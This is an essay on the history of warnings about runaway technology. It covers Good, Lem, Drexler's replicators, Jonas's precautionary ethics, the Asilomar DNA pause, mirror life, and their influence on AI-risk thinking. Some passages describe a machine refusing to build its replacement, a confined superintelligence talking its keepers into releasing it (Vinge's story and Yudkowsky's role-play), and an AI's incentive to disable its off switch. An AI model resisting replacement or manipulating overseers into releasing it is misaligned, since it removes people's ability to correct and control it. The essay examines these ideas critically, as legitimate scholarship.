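Good's condition about docility is strange because it makes people depend on the machine to tell them how to control it. The machine's answer is of little use unless they can trust it or check it themselves, and if they can trust it, they already have much of the control they want.

The condition also has to hold for every later machine. If each generation has a 99% chance of being as docile as its predecessor, the chance that a hundred generations in a row will be docile is about 37%. The real chance could be higher, since a docile machine might take great care over its successor. But it would be trying to control something more intelligent than itself, which is the same problem people had with the first machine.

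Good noticed in 1962 that a selfish machine might refuse to design a better one that would replace it. His solution was to let the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger, so that it would have no reason to refuse. But people would then lose a convenient opportunity to inspect the new design before switching it on.

Some critics thought machines could not have motives because they do not feel pleasure or pain. Good replied that a homing missile behaves as if it had a motive, and that machines might be able to feel after all. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) later made a similar point about chess programs, which pursue a goal effectively without being conscious. For Good, as for Norbert Wiener, Arthur Samuel's objection that a machine has no will therefore does not settle the matter.

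In the 1962 essay, Good wanted a single machine under United Nations control. If America and Russia built the first two, he expected the machines to hold a summit conference and presumably decide to connect to each other. He offered this as a possible route to world government. But neither government would have made the decision, so both would have lost control of their machines, even if the result was peaceful.

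Good began the 1965 paper by writing that the survival of man depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. By 1998 he had changed his mind. In a biographical note from that year, which Barrat found, Good wrote of himself in the third person and suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He believed that international competition would make it impossible to stop machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

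### Lem and the advice nobody can check

People could also lose control to a perfectly docile machine, as Stanisław Lem, the Polish novelist who wrote *Solaris*, explained in his philosophical work *Summa Technologiae* (1964). Lem started from the idea of a machine that amplifies intelligence, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had already proposed. Ashby argued in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956) that machines could exceed the human intellect as engines exceed human muscle.

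Lem thought that only a very complex regulator could manage something as complex as a national economy, and that nobody would understand how such a regulator worked. He called it a "black box". He argued that people can build and use things they don't understand, because they already use their own brains, and an athlete can jump without knowing which nerves and muscles are responsible. Good similarly thought that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuits whose behaviour his theory could only partly explain.

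Lem began with a proposal by the British management scientist Stafford Beer for a steel mill whose controlling computer would respond to changes in prices, supplies and demand as an animal responds to its surroundings. Beer put a board of owners above the computer to make the important decisions. Lem replied that the computer would make moral decisions anyway, whenever the best way to run the mill was to cut wages or dismiss workers. If a manager had to approve each of these decisions, the computer would no longer be regulating the mill by itself. Without that approval, it might run the mill so well that it bankrupted every competitor and damaged the whole economy.

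He then imagined a larger black box that supervises all the others and keeps the standard of living high. It calculates that the population is growing too fast and plans to put a harmless chemical that reduces fertility into the drinking water. The designers anticipated this sort of thing, so the box must publish every change it intends to make, and a board of human advisers can stop it with a safety brake. The advisers use the brake to block the plan.

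Lem thought most cases would be less obvious. Suppose a medicine against tooth decay causes a genetic mutation, and a treatment for baldness causes another. Neither mutation has any effect alone, but people who inherit both are less fertile. The black box has no data about genes. It detects only that births fall where people use the tooth medicine, and reports this to the advisers, as its rules require. The advisers test the medicine on animals and find no effect on fertility, because the animals are not treated for baldness. The box goes on promoting the medicine, and the population declines.

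The advisers in Lem's story act properly, and the machine hides nothing from them. Lem insisted that it was no "electronic Satan", only a device that looks for correlations. The brake works, but the advisers have no reason to use it, and using it whenever they felt uneasy would stop the regulation on which the economy has come to depend. Wiener's factory owner lacked the information he needed to stop his machines, though he would have understood it, whereas Lem's advisers receive the information on time and draw a reasonable but wrong conclusion from it.

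The example is contrived, and its slowness gives people some protection. The effect would take at least a generation to appear in the statistics, so a census office could notice the falling births even if it could not explain them. The government could also try the medicine in one province for thirty years before allowing it elsewhere. But a government can seldom wait that long, and it could not run separate trials of everything the box recommends. The advisers also could not test every combination of medicines, just as Perrow's engineers could not test every combination of parts.

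Lem's warning is strongest where people have no independent way to judge the results. People often follow advice they cannot check, from doctors for example, and they are usually right to, because they can compare one doctor with another and doctors learn from treating many patients. But a country has only one economy, and if a single black box has been running it for years, nobody can say what would have happened otherwise.

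*Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* (Brown, 2026) quotes Lem's view that there would be no "revolt" of thinking machines, because the idea came from imagining machines as people. He expected dangers that nobody could yet imagine. In his story *Golem XIV* (1973), the American military develops a computer of superhuman intelligence, which announces that it has no interest in the Pentagon's doctrines. The generals lose control of it because it cares about other things, not because it wants power.

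### Drexler's replicators

A machine does not need intelligence to copy itself. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler described "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would build things atom by atom. With the right instructions and materials, an assembler could build another assembler.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reproduces Drexler's estimate of how fast a machine could copy itself. His replicator has several tiny arms, a simple computer and a tape that holds the instructions. He put the total at less than 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to be safe. An arm that places a million atoms a second would finish a copy in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is roughly how long a bacterium takes to replicate in good conditions.

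Ten hours contain 36 periods of 1,000 seconds. A machine that only made copies of itself, one after another, would produce 36 copies in that time. But each copy also makes copies, so the number doubles in every period:

- after 1 period there are 2 replicators
- after 10 periods (2 hours 47 minutes) there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024
- after 20 periods (5 hours 33 minutes) there are 2²⁰, or about a million
- after 36 periods (10 hours) there are 2³⁶, or about 69 billion

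These 69 billion machines would be very easy to miss. If their atoms weigh about as much as carbon atoms, all the machines together weigh less than one and a half milligrams. Thirty doublings later, they weigh about a tonne and a half. Someone who first noticed them at ten hours would have only eight hours and twenty minutes to act before they reached that weight.

Drexler was describing replicators in a bottle of chemicals, and he pointed out that the chemicals would run out long before the numbers became absurd. He feared replicators that did not depend on such a supply. In passages that Freitas and Merkle also quote, he imagined tough artificial "bacteria" that could eat almost anything, spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The Foresight Institute, which Drexler helped to found, says this became known as the "gray goo problem" and quotes his warning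 that it could begin with a simple laboratory accident.

### Food, heat and sticky atoms

Real bacteria have been able to double this quickly for billions of years without consuming the world. They run out of food, poison themselves with their waste, and get eaten by other organisms. In a dense colony, only the bacteria near the edge still have food, so the colony soon stops doubling and just spreads outwards. Drexler answered that engineers might improve on evolution, as they had by making aircraft faster than birds. But aircraft need fuel made for them. A replicator that could eat almost anything would need chemical equipment to break down many different materials, and it would have to copy that equipment too.

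The simpler replicators that engineers actually proposed needed more specific conditions to work. In one later design that Freitas and Merkle describe, the replicators float in a special chemical bath that supplies the fuel and molecules they need. A replicator of that kind would run out of fuel and stop working if it escaped.

Heat sets another limit, because taking molecules apart and putting them back together releases energy. Robert Freitas calculated in 2000 that replicators slow enough to warm the earth by only about 4°C would need around twenty months to consume the biosphere. Faster ones would be hotter and therefore easier to detect. Replicators that consumed the biosphere in "a matter of days" would probably be noticed, though people might still be unable to stop them.

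The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley doubted that anyone could build Drexler's assemblers. He argued in 2001 that an assembler's fingers would be too fat to fit into the space where the atoms react, and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler replied that living cells build proteins without such fingers. Cells show that some molecular machines are possible, but they work in water with a limited range of materials, so they do not show that an assembler could make almost anything. Experiments have not settled the argument. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, which assesses Drexler's 1992 textbook, says critics commonly complain of very little experimental progress since then, and calls the technical record mixed.

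### Factories that stay where they are

In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that useful nanotechnology did not need free-living replicators. Production could still grow exponentially, according to the abstract on the Foresight Institute's website, because a small set of machines inside a factory could build a larger set, and so on until the factory was big enough to start making products. The machines would stop without power, materials and instructions from outside.

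Such a factory is also a better design than a free-living replicator, which has to carry its own computer, instructions and equipment for finding and processing food, and must spend time copying all of them. Machines in a factory can share these things. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) called grey goo an "obsolete distraction" and wrote that systems which do not replicate themselves are simpler and more efficient, so a manufacturer would have no commercial reason to build dangerous self-replicating ones.

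Drexler still thought that the laws of physics allowed runaway replicators, but that someone would have to build one on purpose, with great difficulty and for little benefit. He and Phoenix were more worried that governments would use the new factories to make large numbers of weapons, which would not need to copy themselves. That danger would begin with misuse rather than a laboratory accident.

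Their solution works because a physical machine needs supplies that its owner can withhold. A computer program needs only computers, and by the late 1980s thousands of them were connected to one another. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. It checked whether a computer already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed another anyway, because Morris wanted to prevent administrators from keeping it out with a fake copy. That rate was far too high, and copies piled up until the computers could do almost nothing else. By a common estimate the program reached about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the network. That night a friend of Morris posted an anonymous apology with instructions for stopping the program, but the network was so disrupted that hardly anyone received it in time. Programmers at several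 universities worked out how to stop the program within a day or so.

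## The case for restraint under uncertainty

Robert Morris could have tried his program on a few isolated computers before he released it. No such trial is possible when a harm appears only after the whole world has adopted a technology, or when the first failure would leave no chance to try again. Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who taught in New York, asked what people may do in such cases. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued from metaphysics rather than religion that people should act on the worse forecast when humanity itself is at stake.

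### Why the bad forecast counts for more

Jonas thought that older systems of ethics had never needed such a rule. His 1972 address *Technology and Responsibility* discusses the chorus in Sophocles' *Antigone* that describes man ploughing the earth and fishing the sea. The Greeks thought the earth was ageless and the sea inexhaustible, so nothing people did could upset either. People could therefore limit their moral duties to neighbours and contemporaries. Jonas held that people are responsible for whatever they have power over, and modern technology affects the whole biosphere and people not yet born.

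He was less worried about nuclear war, which he thought "sane fear" could prevent with relative ease, than about the peaceful growth of production, consumption and population, from which everyone benefits. (His book came out in the year of NORAD's simulated attack, so "relative ease" was optimistic.)

His second premise is that knowledge lags behind this power. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) explains that Jonas wanted better forecasting but expected it always to fall short of technology's effects, and that he regarded every quantitative prediction in ecology as still uncertain. His third premise rules out giving such forecasts less weight, as an economist might, when they concern everyone. A person may gamble with their own savings and can hardly avoid some risk to other people's, but may not stake "the existence or the essence of man as a whole".

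The rule follows from these premises. Suppose one forecast is that a technology will bring great benefits, another is that it will end humanity, and nobody can tell which is right. If people wrongly believe the bad forecast, they lose the benefits, at least for a time, but if they wrongly believe the good one, nobody is left to learn from the mistake. Jonas admitted that his approach was one-sided and cited Aristotle's advice to lean away from the fault one is more likely to commit. That advice suits people who are too enthusiastic about technology, but not people who are already too frightened of it.

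Jonas called his method a "heuristics of fear", a heuristic being an aid to discovery. People often learn what they value only when they see it threatened, so imagining even an unlikely disaster can teach them something. But hardly anyone naturally fears for people who will live in 2300, so Jonas thought we have a duty to imagine what might happen to them and a second duty to let the thought move us. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a strong normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, argues that this second duty is a stronger claim than saying such fear would be fitting, useful or virtuous.

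Jonas also defended alarmists whose predictions don't come true. Their purpose is to prevent the disaster, he wrote, and "to have been wrong may be their merit". This defense fits Molina and Rowland, whose warning about the ozone layer helped to limit the damage. But anyone who raises a false alarm can use the same defense, and it can be very difficult to find out whether a warning prevented the harm or was mistaken.

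### Genuine human life

Jonas's basic imperative was to act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine life", which required more than survival. He thought Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* was useful for reflecting on this. Humanity still exists in the novel, but its rulers breed and drug a contented population in which hardly anyone can be responsible for anything.

Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux (2020), in *The Dialectical Dynamic of Life's Self-Preservation in Hans Jonas' Philosophical Biology*, distinguish two duties in this imperative. The first is to ensure that human beings will exist. The second concerns their condition, above all their capacity to be "truly human", which for Jonas included being able to take responsibility. Their happiness also matters, but less urgently. Jonas called this an "emergency ethics", meant to keep possibilities open rather than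 to achieve any particular ideal of humanity.

The philosopher Paul Ricœur objected that Jonas could not derive all this from biology. Living things do try to preserve themselves, but that doesn't explain why anyone should preserve human dignity. Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux reply that, for Jonas, organisms do more than preserve themselves. They survive by constantly replacing their matter, so even a bacterium has to keep changing to stay alive, and evolution extends this openness until it produces human beings.

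This makes Jonas's biology richer, but a description of what life does still doesn't establish what anyone ought to do. Jonas seems to have seen the gap. In an endnote that Dinneen discusses, he conceded that his axiom that having purposes is better than having none exploits a preference his readers already have. The thesis *On the Outcry of Mute Things* calls his proof that humanity ought to exist untenable but argues that the conclusion can be rescued. Most people need no proof that extinction would be terrible. The duty to preserve the human "essence" is harder to apply, because people disagree about what that essence includes, and a cautious official could use the duty to forbid almost any new medical treatment.

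### Two bets

Suppose a new technology would almost certainly make everyone 1% richer but had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is 8,000 deaths. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year, and most countries accept this for the sake of transport, so weighing expected harms against benefits might favour the technology. But humanity survives road accidents and can build safer roads, whereas it could not recover from extinction, so Jonas's rule forbids the technology.

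Counting future people brings the two approaches closer. If another hundred generations of the same size would otherwise have lived, the average loss rises to about 800,000 lives. But if the chance of extinction is one in a trillion, the average loss is less than one life, even with those generations included. Someone comparing averages would then accept the bet, while Jonas's rule, taken literally, would still forbid it. This is a serious weakness in the rule, because an ingenious person can imagine how almost anything might lead to extinction.

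Physicists faced a real version of the problem before the first nuclear test in July 1945. Edward Teller had raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, told the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would not have gone ahead if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had done some of the calculations, later insisted that there had never been any chance of this, because the reaction could not sustain itself. Bethe's approach suggests that Jonas's rule should apply only when scientists know of a way the catastrophe could happen and cannot rule it out.

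The rule is harder to apply when caution is also dangerous. A government might have to decide whether to build rockets that can push asteroids off course. The rockets could stop a very large asteroid from ending human life, though impacts on that scale come perhaps once in a hundred million years. But somebody could also use them to push a harmless asteroid towards the earth, as the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994. Building the rockets and not building them both stake the existence of humanity, so the rule forbids both, even though the government has to do one or the other.

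The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this the standard objection to strong forms of precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005): restraint carries risks too. The objection is much older than his book. In *The Freedoms and the Control of Science* (1972), the geneticist Joshua Lederberg wrote that nobody can foresee all the consequences of adopting an innovation, "or not adopting it, for that matter". Kahn made the same kind of argument against stopping economic growth.

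Jonas's discussion of what a statesman may risk partly resolves the contradiction. He allowed a statesman to stake everything his nation has to avert a supreme evil, but not to gain a supreme good. Read this way, the rule forbids gambling with humanity for an improvement that people could live without. The first bet is plainly such a gamble, but the asteroid rockets are not. The rule therefore no longer contradicts itself, though it still doesn't tell the government what to do.

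Another reply is to choose whichever course has the smaller chance of extinction and to consider other benefits only if the chances are about equal. If the rockets would reduce the yearly danger from asteroids by one in a hundred million but add a one-in-a-million danger of misuse, the government should not build them. This rule is reasonable, but it requires estimates that Jonas thought people often could not make. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that people should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome only when they have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about the extra gains and find some of the possible outcomes unacceptable. His conditions exclude many silly uses of precaution, but they don't settle a case in which the worst outcome of every option is extinction.

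When estimates fail, the best remaining guide is probably Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that people can reverse. A government that decides against rockets for deflecting asteroids can change its mind next year, since large asteroids are rare and astronomers would probably see one coming. The case for waiting is much weaker during an epidemic.

### A well-informed tyranny

Jonas doubted that democracies could show such restraint, because voters enjoy the benefits of consumption now and the people who will suffer from it later have no vote. He wondered whether a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny" might do better, and thought that a Marxist government without utopian dreams might persuade people to live frugally. As a last resort, he thought, rulers might have to deceive the public for its own good, as the rulers in Plato's *Republic* did with their "noble lie", although he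 hoped the grim truth might inspire people instead.

According to Dinneen, Kerry Whiteside accused Jonas of comparing real democracies with an idealised communist state, and Marianna Gensabella Furnari found the noble lie self-contradictory because it imposes by force a responsibility that ought to come from freedom. In reply to Whiteside, Dinneen points out that Jonas did discuss the failings of actual communist governments. He also thinks Jonas's talk of tyranny was itself a use of the heuristics of fear, meant to frighten people into restraining themselves before anyone had to compel them.

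Jonas wrote that the solution should come "freely if possible, compelled if necessary". This supports Dinneen's reading, but it is also consistent with reluctant authoritarianism.

The bigger difficulty is the phrase "well-informed", because people who discover a harm under a dictatorship have good reasons to keep quiet. Soviet planners diverted the rivers that fed the Aral Sea, which began to shrink in the 1960s, and the government concealed the 1957 explosion of a nuclear waste tank in the Urals for decades. In the United States, Rachel Carson was free to publish what she knew about DDT, and a ban eventually followed. Jonas's pessimism looks better founded on carbon dioxide, which democracies have handled worse because the remedy requires almost everyone to change.

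### The biologists' pause

In 1974 a group of biologists restrained their own research without coercion or deception. The year before, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had shown how to join pieces of DNA from different organisms and insert them into a bacterium, which copied the new DNA whenever it divided. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford had already postponed a plan to give *E. coli* DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, because colleagues feared that the bacteria might spread the virus's genes to people.

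Time's *Doomsday* recounts how, in the summer of 1973, Cohen described his latest work to about 140 biologists at a private meeting in New Hampshire. The meeting led to a public letter of concern, and then to a committee under Berg. In July 1974 Berg and ten others asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would add DNA from animal viruses. They had no evidence that anyone had come to harm. As far as anyone knows, all university laboratories complied.

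About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated risk. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air. Sydney Brenner also proposed using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. On the last evening, lawyers explained that scientists might have to pay damages if an accident hurt somebody, which helped to focus the discussion.

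The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. The Los Angeles Times' *A New Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (1976) reported that the guidelines ended the voluntary pause, banned some experiments and graded the rest by risk. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* describes four levels of physical security, from P-1, roughly ordinary good practice, to P-4, which resembled a biological weapons laboratory. Some work also required bacteria weakened so that no more than one in a hundred million could maintain the new DNA under conditions like those outside the laboratory. A millilitre of dense culture holds about a billion bacteria, so a spill that size might leave ten survivors.

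### Chargaff and Lederberg

Erwin Chargaff was a biochemist whose measurements had helped James Watson and Francis Crick work out the structure of DNA. In a 1976 letter to *Science*, he wrote that people can stop splitting atoms or using aerosols, but "you cannot recall a new form of life". According to forum (2015), he believed that scientists had mistreated two nuclei, first the atom's and then the cell's, and had crossed a boundary they should have respected.

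Chargaff was right that nobody can recall an organism once it thrives in the wild, as Australian farmers had found with rabbits. But laboratory bacteria usually die out there, because they have to compete with wild relatives while copying extra DNA that does them no good. His argument is therefore strongest for an organism with some advantage over its competitors, and in 1976 nobody could be sure that scientists would never make one by accident.

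He and Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist at Caltech, had another objection. Time quotes Chargaff asking whether scientists had the right to counteract "the evolutionary wisdom of millions of years", while Sinsheimer feared the results of breaching a natural barrier between species. This was less convincing, because bacteria in the gut have always lived among fragments of their hosts' DNA. Bernard Davis, a microbiologist at Harvard, was so confident that he publicly offered to drink the recombinant material. (His survival would have been poor evidence about anything slower than food poisoning.)

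Lederberg, who had shared a Nobel Prize for showing that bacteria exchange genes, opposed any control that deliberately reduced knowledge. One reason he gave in his 1972 article, written before the pause, was that people need knowledge to discover hazards. He wrote that nobody would have thought to look for genetic damage from radiation without Hermann Muller's obscure experiments on fruit flies. He accepted legal limits on experiments with human subjects, and he thought it was much easier to refuse the premature use of a new technology than to remove an old one. His article thus supports letting scientists investigate freely while governments control what people do with the results.

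Recombinant DNA didn't fit this division, since the experiment itself might cause the harm. Lederberg was still one of the few at Asilomar to oppose the final statement, because he feared that temporary rules would become law. In 1977 members of Congress introduced about a dozen bills to regulate the research. None passed, and officials, who could revise the guidelines without a new law, loosened them.

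The restrictions on recombinant DNA research did some harm in the meantime. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to take its work to a British military laboratory at Porton Down for the required level of security, and contamination ruined the experiment. Still, a rival group succeeded that year with synthetic DNA, and human insulin made by bacteria went on sale in 1982.

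At first, the public had no part in any of this. Daniel Callahan (1977), director of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, told a forum at the National Academy of Sciences that the public must have a central role in making the policy. By then Cambridge, Massachusetts, had already given its residents such a role. In the summer of 1976, the city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of residents who did no such research. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the work go ahead with a few extra safeguards, and the council agreed. These voters' representatives were neither reckless nor hysterical, though one city's decision doesn't refute Jonas.

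### How much the pause proves

The National Institutes of Health relaxed the guidelines substantially in 1979, and within a few years most experiments needed no special approval. By then, scientists had tested some of the original fears. In one set of experiments, researchers working under maximum containment gave mice bacteria containing the DNA of a mouse tumour virus. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus, and in most forms did not infect the mice at all.

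*Reason* complained that the hazards had been hypothetical, since five years of work with billions of altered bacteria had not hurt anyone. But billions of copies of the same bacterium are not billions of separate tests, and scientists had made them under precautions. There is better evidence from the decades after the rules loosened, when laboratories worldwide did this work routinely without causing the epidemics people feared in 1974. Berg's group had therefore probably overestimated the danger. Jonas might have replied that the group was still right to pause, since it could not have known this and the delay was short.

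The pause shows that scientists can halt promising research before anyone has been hurt, even when they lose a lead over their rivals by doing so. But their circumstances were unusually favourable. Only a small number of laboratories could do the work, most of the scientists knew one another, and a few public agencies paid for nearly all of it. There was hardly any industry yet. The scientists also knew roughly how the pause would end, because Berg's letter had called for a conference to decide what to do next.

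The Asilomar pause doesn't show that a voluntary pause works against someone determined to continue in secret. Soviet scientists attended the conference, but in 1974 their government was setting up Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme that used genetic engineering to make more dangerous germs. The organisers had deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda. The pause also doesn't show what would have happened if the experiments had been as dangerous as people feared. In that case, a faulty filter in a single maximum-containment (P-4) laboratory could have caused the harm that everyone else's restraint was meant to prevent.

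### Mirror life

In February 2025 about three hundred scientists, ethicists, officials and others met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the first meeting there. They discussed hypothetical mirror life and several subjects that the first meeting had avoided or could not have known about, including biological weapons, artificial intelligence and organisms designed for use outside the laboratory.

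Many biological molecules have a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves. Proteins in nature consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have the reverse forms. Chemists already make single mirror molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body's enzymes have trouble breaking them down. That resistance could also make a living mirror cell very dangerous. Immune systems recognise most microbes by the shape of their molecules, and the viruses that kill bacteria recognise their hosts the same way, so a mirror bacterium might escape both.

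In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror organisms and published a 299-page technical report. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that several of them had regarded such organisms as a long-term goal. They thought the ability to make one was at least ten years away. The group was trying to act at the early stage of Collingridge's dilemma, unlike Berg's colleagues, who had paused work they already knew how to do.

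Chargaff's warning applies much better to mirror life than it did to the research of 1976. A weakened laboratory bacterium usually loses to its wild competitors, but a mirror bacterium might have few enemies. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, a leading researcher on synthetic cells, says that no biological containment is absolute, according to HuffPost Greece's *«Mirror Life»*. He has also said that "pretty much everyone agrees" that making mirror life is a very bad idea (*Nature*, quoted in Ireland (2026), *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*).

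The danger remains uncertain. A mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could digest, and kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The Danger of Mirror Life") reports that British scientific advisers think its reversed molecules might also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. Nobody can settle this by experiment without making a mirror bacterium. But Jonas's rule doesn't require certainty, and this case resembles the first bet more than the second. Chemists can make the useful molecules without making an organism, so people would give up little by never creating one. The strongest counterargument is that someone may build one secretly while everyone else knows too little to defend against it, although researchers could study many defences with mirror molecules alone.

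*How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) describes scientists pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions. In July 2026 the RAND Corporation proposed a strategy to prevent anyone, anywhere, from creating mirror life, and specialists met in Singapore that September to discuss the problem, kz24.news reports. Specialists disagree about where restrictions should begin, including whether they should cover the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the apparatus cells use to make proteins. It could produce mirror drugs much more cheaply than chemists can, but it would also be one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell to build.

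## How the older arguments entered the debate on AI

Scientists met at Asilomar in 2025 because others had met there in 1975, so the first meeting clearly influenced the second. It is harder to tell where today's warnings about AI came from. Freethink's article on Norbert Wiener claims his concerns have "no doubt influenced" those of his successors, but it gives no example of a successor who had read him.

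An old text can be related to a newer one in three ways. The later author may cite the earlier one. Both may have drawn on the same source, such as a folk tale or a third book. Or the two texts may only resemble each other, because people who think about the same problem often reach the same answer. A citation is the easiest to check, but it doesn't prove that the later author got the idea from the earlier text, since scholars sometimes find a distinguished predecessor to cite after they have made up their minds.

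One of Wiener's essays almost certainly did not influence the debate on AI. In 1949 he drafted a piece for the *New York Times* predicting that machines would do what people ask, and not "what we ought to ask them to do", which is very like what AI researchers say today. The editor wanted him to combine two drafts, Wiener declined, and the surviving draft stayed in an archive until the newspaper published extracts in 2013. Anyone who learned this idea from Wiener before then must have learned it from his other work.

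### Good, Vinge and their readers

The best-documented line of influence starts with I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, discussed it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA. He quoted Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine at length and thought Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences".

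Vinge took the word "singularity" from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's account of a conversation with John von Neumann. They had discussed how accelerating progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Vinge noted that von Neumann was apparently thinking of ordinary technical progress. The idea that superhuman machines would cause this change came from Good.

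Vinge rejected Good's hope that the machine might remain a docile tool. K. Eric Drexler had suggested confining such a machine and examining its results before using them. Vinge replied by asking readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. For each minute that passed for the masters, the prisoner would have nearly two years, in which he could work out "helpful advice" that would also set him free. If the masters ignored his advice, they would have little reason to keep him. Vinge also doubted that built-in rules would work, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able, and competitors would build the more dangerous version.

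In September 1998 Vinge discussed his ideas on the Extropians email list, whose members hoped that technology would extend human life and intelligence. A selection of the posts (Finney, Hanson and colleagues 1998) includes two by Vinge and two by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had just turned nineteen and later became one of the best-known writers on the danger of AI. In 2002 Yudkowsky acted out a version of the prison story. He played a confined AI in typed conversations and persuaded two people to release it, although both had been sure they would refuse. He kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge what persuaded them. Both people also knew that releasing him would do no harm.

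Yudkowsky also cites Good directly, naming his thesis in the first sentence of a 2013 report on how fast an intelligence explosion might go. But he had already come across the idea as a teenager in a book of Vinge's stories, so Vinge probably influenced him first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes Good's definition in the opening chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014). Yudkowsky and Bostrom both added a claim that Good had barely touched on, that a machine can be extremely intelligent and still have almost any goal, so making it more intelligent would not by itself make it care about people.

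### Wiener and Russell

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, quotes Wiener's 1960 warning that the purpose put into a machine should be the one we really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". Russell calls the danger of a wrongly stated purpose the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat.

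Wiener wanted designers to be sure of a machine's purpose in advance. Russell thinks they never can be, so he wants machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. Suppose a machine calculates that its plan has a 60% chance of leaving its owner 10 points better off and a 40% chance of leaving the owner 20 points worse off. If it goes ahead, the average result is a loss of 2 points, and if it switches itself off, the result is zero. If it lets the owner decide, and the owner knows whether the plan is good, only good plans go ahead and the average gain is 6 points. The machine therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch. A machine that was certain its plan was good would have no such reason. The calculation assumes that the owner judges correctly and in time, so it does not remove Wiener's worry about speed.

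Some later arguments resemble Wiener's without necessarily deriving from them. In 2017 Nate Soares, who then ran the research institute Yudkowsky had founded, explained the problem of badly specified goals with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, which Wiener had also used. Soares used the 1940 Disney version, and the story was famous long before Wiener wrote about it, so Soares need not have taken it from Wiener.

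### Joy's essay

Seven years after Vinge's paper, a much larger audience read a warning in the magazine *Wired* by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) treated robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology as one danger because, in his view, their products could all copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once," he wrote, "but one bot can become many".

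He also thought that anyone with the knowledge could use these technologies because, unlike nuclear weapons, they would need no large facilities or rare materials. He therefore feared "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" by small groups or even individuals. This part of his warning is about misuse, while the part about runaway copies is about loss of control.

Joy described how he came to the subject. In the autumn of 1998 he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar, and Kurzweil gave him part of his own forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Joy was particularly troubled by a passage about people becoming dependent on machines. On the next page he discovered that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. Joy called the murders criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

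Joy then read *Robot*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared people to the South American marsupials that died out after a land bridge let in competitors from the north. In 1999 a physicist told Joy that electronic circuits made of single molecules had become practical. Joy went back to Drexler's *Engines of Creation* and was dismayed at how little he remembered of its section on dangers. He also drew on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, Carl Sagan, and the history of Robert Oppenheimer and the atomic bomb. He didn't mention Good or Wiener, although both had written about his field.

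Joy wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research, a policy he called relinquishment. His main precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the treaties of 1972 and 1993 on biological and chemical weapons. The example is awkward because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and still set up Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons program. Joy admitted that his policy would need inspections on an unprecedented scale, including of private companies.

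AI fits Bill Joy's group of three dangerous technologies (genetics, nanotechnology and robotics) less well than he thought. Joy feared robots, and considered self-copying software a nuisance that could at worst disable a machine or a network. Most people who now worry about AI worry about software. Companies also need enormous data centres and scarce chips to train the most capable models, so inspectors would have an easier job than Joy expected, at least until someone copies a finished model.

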